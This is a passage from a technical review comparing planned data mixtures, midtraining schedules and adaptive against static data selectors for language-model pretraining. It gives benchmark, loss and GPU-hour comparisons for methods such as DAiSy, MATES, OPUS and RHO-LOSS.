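| Last 1 trillion | 19% | 3% | 9% | 70% | Constant at a tenth |

Tests every 5,000 steps showed that scores on general knowledge levelled off within the first trillion tokens, while scores on code and science kept rising until about 4 trillion. At that point the researchers shifted the mixture towards code and science, and progress on both sped up again. But the learning rate began to fall at the same time, which usually improves a model whatever the data, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new mixture.

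The next change is easier to interpret. Starting from the checkpoint at 6 trillion tokens, Qin and colleagues compared a further modest shift towards code and science with the third phase in the table, using the same low learning rate for both. The third phase did much better on code and science. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 22.0% to 62.8% over the last two phases. But 138 billion tokens of the available questions and answers derive from seed problems in benchmarks such as GSM8K and MATH, so this gain is weak evidence of better mathematical ability in general.

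The effect of question-and-answer data also depended on the training phase. In the third phase, raising its share above 30% hurt performance on code. In the fourth, raising it from 30% to 70% improved the average code score from 47.2% to 52.4% after 419 billion tokens. The learning rate was constant and equal in both phases, so it can't explain the difference. Qin and colleagues think the balanced third phase prepared the model for the larger share, but they also suspect that the earlier damage came from overfitting a small number of code questions. Averaged over all the benchmarks, 70% beat 30% in both phases, so the best share changed for code but perhaps not for the model as a whole.

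### When should specialized text arrive?

In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) trained Pythia models on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text, and varied when they started adding specialized text. (They are a different team from the one that recorded the order in which abilities emerge.) They then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on similar text.

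The specialized text had to match the target to lower the loss much. With a 1-billion-parameter model, using code for 20% of the text lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, and using mathematics for 12% lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. Adding instructions, general questions and answers, or better web text changed the loss by at most 0.002 on any of the four targets.

For the timing tests, the researchers trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters and added code to the training mix after 12 to 105 billion tokens, at a share of 10% to 80%. A share of 80% was best when the code was added early, but much worse than 10% when it was added at 105 billion tokens.

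Using a larger share of code didn't make up for introducing it later. Results were worse with 20% code starting at 63 billion tokens than with 10% starting at 42 billion, and worse still with 30% starting at 84 billion, although the total amount of code rose from 8.6 to about 13 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model becomes less able to adapt as training goes on.

The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which offers a simpler explanation for some of this. If the rate fell to zero, the models in these three runs trained on code at an average of 30%, 19% and 9% of the peak rate. Multiplying these averages by the amount of code shows that code had less than half as much weight in the third run as in the first. But this doesn't explain why 80% code did worse than 10% code at the latest start, since both runs had the same learning rates and the 80% run had eight times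 as much code. Perhaps such a sudden change disrupts a model that has too little training left to recover.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also finds an advantage in introducing specialized text early. Models trained on this text during pretraining outperformed models trained on it only during fine-tuning.

### What a plan cannot do

A planned schedule can save good text for later and match it to the learning rate, which a one-step selector can't do. But the plan is usually based on smaller or earlier runs, and the timing may not carry over. For example, a developer who planned from the smallest Pythia models would have missed the crossover from literature to science that Nishida and colleagues found in larger ones. The plan also can't respond if the new model learns faster than expected or if the data contain more near-duplicates than the developer thought. And a phased mixture changes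 only the share of each source, so it can't favour the useful documents within a source.

In practice, planned and adaptive schedules are not clearly distinct. Qin and colleagues changed their mixture after they saw benchmark scores level off, so they were adapting to the model, though slowly and by hand. Another team that copied their recipe would be making the same changes on a schedule fixed in advance.

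Direct comparisons of planned and adaptive schedules are rare. On the artificial LEGO task, the adaptive method Skill-It did far better than a planned easy-to-hard curriculum, but a fixed mixture with equal shares came close to Skill-It, so the curriculum was a poor plan to compare against. In Zhao and colleagues' fairer comparison of mixtures, adapting to the model added little benefit beyond the planned schedule.

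None of these studies compares a planned order with a live selector for choosing individual documents from the same data. Zhang and colleagues leave adaptive curricula to future work. Fan and Jaggi's cost analysis compares DAiSy with a similarity scorer, DSIR, OPUS and MATES, none of which follows a planned order. *OptiSelect* (2026) distinguishes filters, which determine what data is used for training, from live selectors, which determine what the model trains on next. A fixed curriculum also determines what comes next, but it doesn't respond to the model's current state.

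Researchers could test this by recording, in order, every document that a selector picks during training, then training two new models without a selector, one on the recorded sequence and one on the same documents shuffled. If the shuffled version did as well as the original run, the selector would have helped only by choosing good documents. If the recorded order did better than the shuffled one and matched the original run, a fixed schedule could replace the selector. Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test by reusing a good order with new starting parameters, but their models were very small.

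## Does adaptive selection beat static selection at equal cost?

Researchers can compare adaptive and static selection in three ways. They can train every model on the same number of tokens to see which method finds better text, but this ignores the computation used to find it. They can give every method the same total computation, so a slow selector leaves less for training. Or they can run the same scorer twice, once frozen and once refreshed during training, to measure the effect of adaptation alone. The gains reported for GREATS, OPUS and MATES come mostly from comparisons at equal training tokens.

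### When scoring counts against the budget

In 2023, *No Train No Gain* compared two early selectors with ordinary training at equal total computation. Selective backprop trains mostly on the examples with the highest loss, and RHO-LOSS trains on those with the highest reducible loss. The researchers trained 120-million-parameter BERT models for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card, and set the learning rate to finish decaying when the time ran out. Models usually perform best after the decay, so a baseline stopped partway through its schedule looks worse than it should.

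After 24 hours, the validation loss was 2.10 with ordinary training, 2.16 with RHO-LOSS and 2.18 with selective backprop. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, ordinary training was clearly ahead after 6 hours, scoring 77.1 compared with 75.7 for RHO-LOSS and 75.3 for selective backprop, but all three scored about 78 after 24 hours. These hours don't include training RHO-LOSS's reference model, because other runs could reuse it.

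RHO-LOSS scored ten candidates for every example it used, which made training take 5.3 times as long. The researchers therefore repeated the 12-hour test without counting selection time, so each selector got as many updates as ordinary training. RHO-LOSS then had a slightly lower validation loss than ordinary training (2.19 compared with 2.21) but a lower GLUE score (77.2 compared with 77.8). Selective backprop had a loss of 2.23 and a score of 77.9. So the time spent scoring explains why the selectors fell behind, but selection brought hardly any gain even when that time wasn't counted. Neither method targeted a particular kind of text, which also matters in later experiments.

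### DAiSy and a static scorer

Fan and Jaggi trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, each on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb. Their target set consisted of training questions from five reasoning benchmarks. The main static baseline, Similarity, ranks documents by how closely their embeddings match the target's average embedding. DAiSy uses the same embeddings and also takes the highest-scoring documents in the buffer.

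The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight benchmarks, five of which supplied the target questions. Random selection scored 43.22 with the smaller model and 49.01 with the larger one.

| Candidate tokens per training token | Similarity, 124 million | DAiSy, 124 million | Similarity, 720 million | DAiSy, 720 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.11 | 45.15 | 51.63 | 52.40 |
| 16 | 45.61 | 46.93 | 52.44 | 53.77 |
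| 64 | 46.38 | 48.52 | 51.84 | 54.11 |

With four candidates, DAiSy and the static scorer perform almost equally at 124 million parameters. DAiSy's lead grows with more candidates, but even with 64, the static scorer achieves 60% of DAiSy's gain over random selection with the smaller model and 55% with the larger one.

The reported averages don't quite match the task scores beside them. Averaging those scores directly reduces DAiSy's lead with 64 candidates to 1.7 points at 124 million parameters and 1.6 at 720 million. The lead is still substantial, but each result comes from a single run.

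DAiSy's lead over Similarity doesn't show that adapting helps, because DAiSy, unlike Similarity, also learns from gradients which documents lower the target loss. A static scorer fitted once to the same gradients might have done nearly as well.

With the 124-million-parameter model, MATES and DSIR did much worse than either of the other methods. MATES averaged 43.61% with five candidates per training token, and DSIR averaged 43.09% with four. But MATES is less selective by design because, unlike DAiSy, it doesn't always take the top documents.

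### DAiSy and a quality filter

Questions from the test benchmarks make a convenient target. Although Fan and Jaggi used only the training questions, a selector that aims at them will favour text that suits the tests. In a second set of runs, the target was 721 web pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or higher, with no benchmark questions. This allows a comparison with a static method that developers actually use, training on randomly chosen FineWeb-Edu pages. These are again average accuracies on the eight benchmarks, in per cent:

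| Training text | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, random | 43.22 | 49.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu, random | 45.09 | 52.15 |
| DAiSy, 4 candidates | 45.00 | 51.68 |
| DAiSy, 16 candidates | 45.34 | 52.88 |
| DAiSy, 64 candidates | 46.47 | 53.05 |

The static filter did slightly better than DAiSy with four candidates. With 64 candidates, DAiSy led by 1.4 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one, but it was also stricter, keeping one in 64 while FineWeb-Edu keeps about one token in twelve. A stricter classifier threshold might have narrowed the gap, though perhaps not by much, since higher-scoring pages hardly helped random selection in the OPUS experiments.

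Fan and Jaggi also tested whether the gains remain after instruction tuning, in which a pretrained model learns from examples of requests and good answers. They tuned the 720-million-parameter models for up to five epochs and took each model's best average on seven reasoning tests. With questions in the chat format used for tuning, DAiSy scored 50.8% with 16 candidates and 51.2% with 64, compared with 50.4% for FineWeb-Edu, a static quality filter, and 46.6% for random selection. With plain questions, FineWeb-Edu scored highest at 53.0%, and DAiSy's best result was 52.7%. DAiSy's advantage over random selection remained after tuning, but its advantage over FineWeb-Edu depended on the question format.

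### A target that gave no gain

In a third set of runs, the target was a sample of ordinary FineWeb pages spread evenly over 16 topics. With this target, DAiSy could not favor a particular kind of text, but it could still select text the model had yet to learn. DAiSy showed no clear gain over random selection. Average accuracy with 4, 16 and 64 candidates was 43.55%, 42.73% and 43.08%, compared with 43.22% for random selection, and the loss on held-out FineWeb text was 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

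This result suggests that most of DAiSy's benefit comes from steering the model towards a narrower target. If its gains in the other runs had come mainly from following what the model had learnt, it should have gained something here too. GREATS also gained little in pretraining when its target came from the training corpus. However, DAiSy might have missed useful differences between documents that the document embeddings don't capture.

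These runs also give a rough idea of the noise. Three settings that made no real difference produced averages up to 0.8 points apart, so leads of a few tenths of a point in the other tables are weak evidence of a real improvement.

Selecting data for the narrower targets made the model worse at other text. With the benchmark questions as the target, the 720-million-parameter model's loss on ordinary FineWeb text rose from 2.59 under random selection to 2.71 with four candidates, 2.88 with 16 and 2.99 with 64. Selecting one token in 64 therefore produced a model that predicted general web text worse than a randomly trained model about a sixth of its size, which had 124 million parameters and a loss of 2.89. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which wasn't part of the target, also fell, from 42.9% to 37.6%.

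Static selection has the same drawback. Selecting by similarity from 64 candidates raised the loss on FineWeb text to 3.02. Training on FineWeb-Edu raised it to 2.81, about the same loss as DAiSy had with 16 candidates and the educational target.

### Other languages

For a multilingual test, Fan and Jaggi trained models with 239 million parameters on web text in Chinese, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. These models have the same layers as the 124-million-parameter models but a larger vocabulary. The table covers runs with high-quality web text as the target. Global-MMLU and INCLUDE are four-option tests, so guessing scores 25%.

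| Training text | Loss on the tests | Global-MMLU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.526 | 25.91% | 27.43% |
| Static quality filter | 3.274 | 27.31% | 29.76% |
| Similarity, 16 candidates | 3.607 | 26.27% | 28.15% |
| DAiSy, 16 candidates | 3.244 | 26.54% | 29.91% |

DAiSy had a slightly lower loss than the static quality filter but also a lower score on Global-MMLU, so the two are about even. This time the filter was stricter, keeping one token in 58 while DAiSy kept one in 16. DAiSy's lead in the English results, where it was the stricter method, may therefore be partly due to its strictness.

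Similarity did worse than random selection on the loss. Only 0.1% of the text it chose was Chinese, compared with half of the pool, so its embeddings apparently separated languages more than they separated good text from bad. The fixed scores were not the cause, and comparing documents only within each language would probably have corrected the problem without updating the scores during training.

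When DAiSy's target was benchmark questions spread equally across all six languages, about 80% of the text it selected with 16 candidates was Chinese. The loss on the benchmarks fell for the first 5 billion tokens, then rose as the model got worse at the other five languages. It ended at 3.500, hardly better than with random selection. The loss ended at 3.447 with four candidates and 3.362 with 64. There is no obvious reason why the middle setting should be the worst, which again shows the need for repeated runs.

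### A pool of 10 billion tokens

Selection helps less when text is scarce. Fan and Jaggi repeated the English experiment with benchmark questions as the target, but limited the pool to 10 billion tokens, so that random selection would use each document 3.4 times. The smaller pool hardly affected random selection, but with 16 candidates per training token, DAiSy's reduction in target loss relative to random selection from all of FineWeb shrank from 0.36 to 0.20.

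The 0.20 figure came from the best decay factor, γ = 0.9. With γ at 0.99 or 0.999, the overfitting described earlier was worst at about 20 billion training tokens. The selector then began to choose more new text, and the model partly recovered. With γ at 0.1 or 0, the target loss fell steadily and was still lower than with random selection.

Fan and Jaggi also tried penalties for redundant text. One lowers a document's score each time the model trains on it. Another lowers the scores of documents whose gradients match AdamW's running average of recent gradients, since the model is already moving in that direction.

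| Method | Target loss | Loss on FineWeb text | Share of the pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3.426 | 3.394 | 16.9% |
| Similarity with repetition penalty | 3.362 | 3.158 | 50.1% |
| DAiSy (γ = 0.9) | 3.325 | 3.081 | 42.6% |
| DAiSy with repetition penalty | 3.352 | 2.934 | 78.5% |
| DAiSy with running-average penalty | 3.305 | 3.043 | 48.5% |

The repetition penalty needs only a count of how often each document has appeared, so a developer could use it with fixed scores and no signal from the model. It closes nearly two thirds of the gap in target loss between Similarity and DAiSy. When both methods have the penalty, their target losses differ by 0.01, although the model trained with DAiSy still predicts general text much better. Much of the benefit of adaptive selection on the target here came from not repeating the same documents.

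### Counting GPU-hours

Fan and Jaggi also measured how long each method takes to train the 124-million-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens. The ranges cover runs with 2 to 64 candidates per training token, and the last column gives the extra operations that each method's developers report.

| Method | GPU-hours | Relative to random selection | Overhead according to its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
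| Random selection | 28.8 | 1 | none |
| Similarity | 32.0–43.5 | 1.1–1.5 | not given |
| DAiSy | 32.6–43.4 | 1.1–1.5 | 5.6% |
| MATES | 76.8 | 2.7 | 28% at 410 million parameters, 13% at 1 billion |
| OPUS | 209 | 7.3 | 4.7% at 1.5 billion parameters |

The figure for OPUS is an extrapolation from the time per step, because the run stopped after 92.6 GPU-hours.

DAiSy and Similarity take almost the same time, so they can be compared fairly without adjusting for it. Much of the time they add over random selection is spent reading embeddings from storage, which matters less for larger models. At 720 million parameters, DAiSy took 6% longer than random selection with four candidates and 12% longer with 64.

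DAiSy also reaches a much lower loss on benchmark questions than random selection for the same GPU-hours. With four candidates, it matched random selection's final target loss with 7.6 times fewer tokens at 124 million parameters and 4.7 times fewer at 720 million. Random selection does better on general web text, however much compute is used. Ratios like these depend on how narrow the target is as well as how good the selector is.

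The GPU-hours don't include computing the embeddings. At the rate estimated earlier, embedding the full text of 64 candidate tokens for every training token would take about 13 times as much computation as training the 124-million-parameter model, and 2.5 times as much as training the larger one. Achieving DAiSy's best results is therefore practical only if many runs share the embeddings or the embeddings cover only a short part of each document. Similarity needs the same embeddings, so leaving them out doesn't affect its comparison with DAiSy.

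After 28.8 GPU-hours, the target loss was 3.52 with random selection, 3.57 with MATES and 3.63 with OPUS. Fan and Jaggi conclude that MATES and OPUS fail to beat random selection at equal compute. But at that point the random-selection run had finished its learning-rate schedule, while MATES was about a third of the way through its run and OPUS was at step 39,000 of 256,000, with its learning rate still close to the peak. *No Train No Gain* describes the same kind of unfair comparison, but here it puts the selectors at a disadvantage. A fair test would give each selector a schedule that finishes in 28.8 GPU-hours.

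Yu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about MATES. They calculated that, at 1 billion parameters, MATES matched the accuracy of training on randomly selected data with 43.3% of the computation, including the computation used for selection. Accuracy rises slowly late in training, so a final gain of 1.1 points can correspond to a large saving in computation.

At 410 million parameters, the static method QuRating needed about four times as much computation as random selection for a gain of 0.7 points. LESS, a static method that compares gradients, needed 39 times as much for a gain of 0.1. These figures count all the scoring toward a single short run, which puts QuRating at a disadvantage because its ratings don't depend on the model being trained and could be reused in later runs.

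### Why the overheads differ so much

For MATES, model size explains most of the gap, since scoring takes a larger share of the computation when the language model is small. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, scoring took 23% as many operations as training for the 410-million-parameter model and 8% as many for the 1-billion-parameter model. At the same rate per token, scoring would take about 80% as many operations as training a 124-million-parameter model.

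The measured times are consistent with this. The first selection round used 80,000 probes and took 9.0 GPU-hours, while later rounds used 20,000 and took 4.7 each. The difference implies that over the whole run, probing took about 16 GPU-hours and scoring took about 27, nearly as long as ordinary training.

The 16 hours of probing took more than half as long as ordinary training here, but probing took only about 15% as long as training in the 1-billion-parameter run. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because a smaller model speeds up both probing and training. Fan and Jaggi measured the effect of every probe on 153,600 tokens of benchmark text, and Yu and colleagues may have used less.

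The gap for OPUS is harder to explain. OPUS reads 512 tokens from each candidate, which was a twelfth of a training sequence for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but a quarter of Fan and Jaggi's 2,048-token sequences. If OPUS scores two candidates for every sequence it keeps, it processes half as many tokens for scoring as for training. But training took 4.35 times as long as normal when OPUS selected whole sequences, and compressing and comparing gradients can explain only part of the remaining slowdown. The software probably matters too, since the total is closer to the factor of more than 3.5 that the OPUS paper gives for a direct implementation than to its 4.7% figure. Selecting single documents took even longer, at 7.3 times the normal training time, presumably because a batch holds more documents than sequences and 512 tokens cover most of a short page.

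Whether such an overhead is worthwhile depends on how many training tokens the selection saves. Wang and colleagues say that in their best setting, with GPT-2 XL on FineWeb-Edu, OPUS with 30 billion tokens matched training on 200 billion, about 6.7 times as many. If so, OPUS would still save time overall with a slowdown of 4.35 times, but not with one of 7.3 times.

### Evidence from later training

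Some of the strongest claims for adaptive methods come from instruction tuning. *DataFlex* describes software that runs many methods under the same conditions, but its tests of selecting and reweighting individual examples all start from pretrained models. When the researchers tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 100,000 examples, the two best adaptive methods scored about 45% on MMLU. Two static selectors scored 34%, and training on all the examples gave 32%.

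The advantage of adaptive selection was smaller or absent with larger models. With Mistral-7B, an adaptive gradient-based selector scored highest, at 45.2%, but a static selector called TSDS scored 42.9% and beat two of the adaptive methods. With Qwen3-14B, TSDS had the highest average over four benchmarks, at 71.5%, and the two adaptive methods tested scored 70.5% and 70.4%. The models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

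Instruction tuning also differs from pretraining in that the dataset is small and the model already knows most of what the examples contain. *DataFlex* tests pretraining only with data mixtures, and the results are inconclusive. A repeat of the 6-billion-token comparison of ODM and DoReMi with a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the methods in the same order, and MMLU scores were again close to chance.

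*Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* proposes ADAPT, a method that keeps all the training examples and gives each its own learning rate, based on similarity scores that change during training. The researchers report that ADAPT outperforms static selection, static mixing and earlier adaptive methods at equal computation, in both pretraining and instruction tuning. But its advantage over the static methods could come from more varied data. Comparing ADAPT with a version that fixes each example's learning rate before training would show how much changing the rates adds.

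### The same scorer, frozen or refreshed

Few studies compare their adaptive selector with a frozen version of it. MATES did worse with frozen predictors, though the frozen predictors had learnt from fewer probes. The Data Weighting Model beat its two frozen versions by 0.3 to 0.8 points with BoolQ excluded. Neither study repeated these runs with other random seeds, and the models had only 370 million to 1 billion parameters. Fan and Jaggi never froze DAiSy's selector, though they could have fitted it during the first few thousand steps and then kept its weights fixed for the rest of the run.

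Within a single run, refreshing a scorer takes little extra computation. A frozen MATES predictor would still score five tokens for every token of training text. Freezing it would save only the probes after the first round, or about 2% of the operations needed for training. Freezing DAiSy's selector would save at most 5.6%. Even a small gain from refreshing would therefore be worthwhile.

Training many models on the same pool favors static selection, because developers can reuse frozen scores but not refreshed ones. For ten models with 1 billion parameters each, scoring the pool once with a frozen MATES predictor would add less than 1% to the computation for each run, compared with 8% if the pool were scored again for every model.
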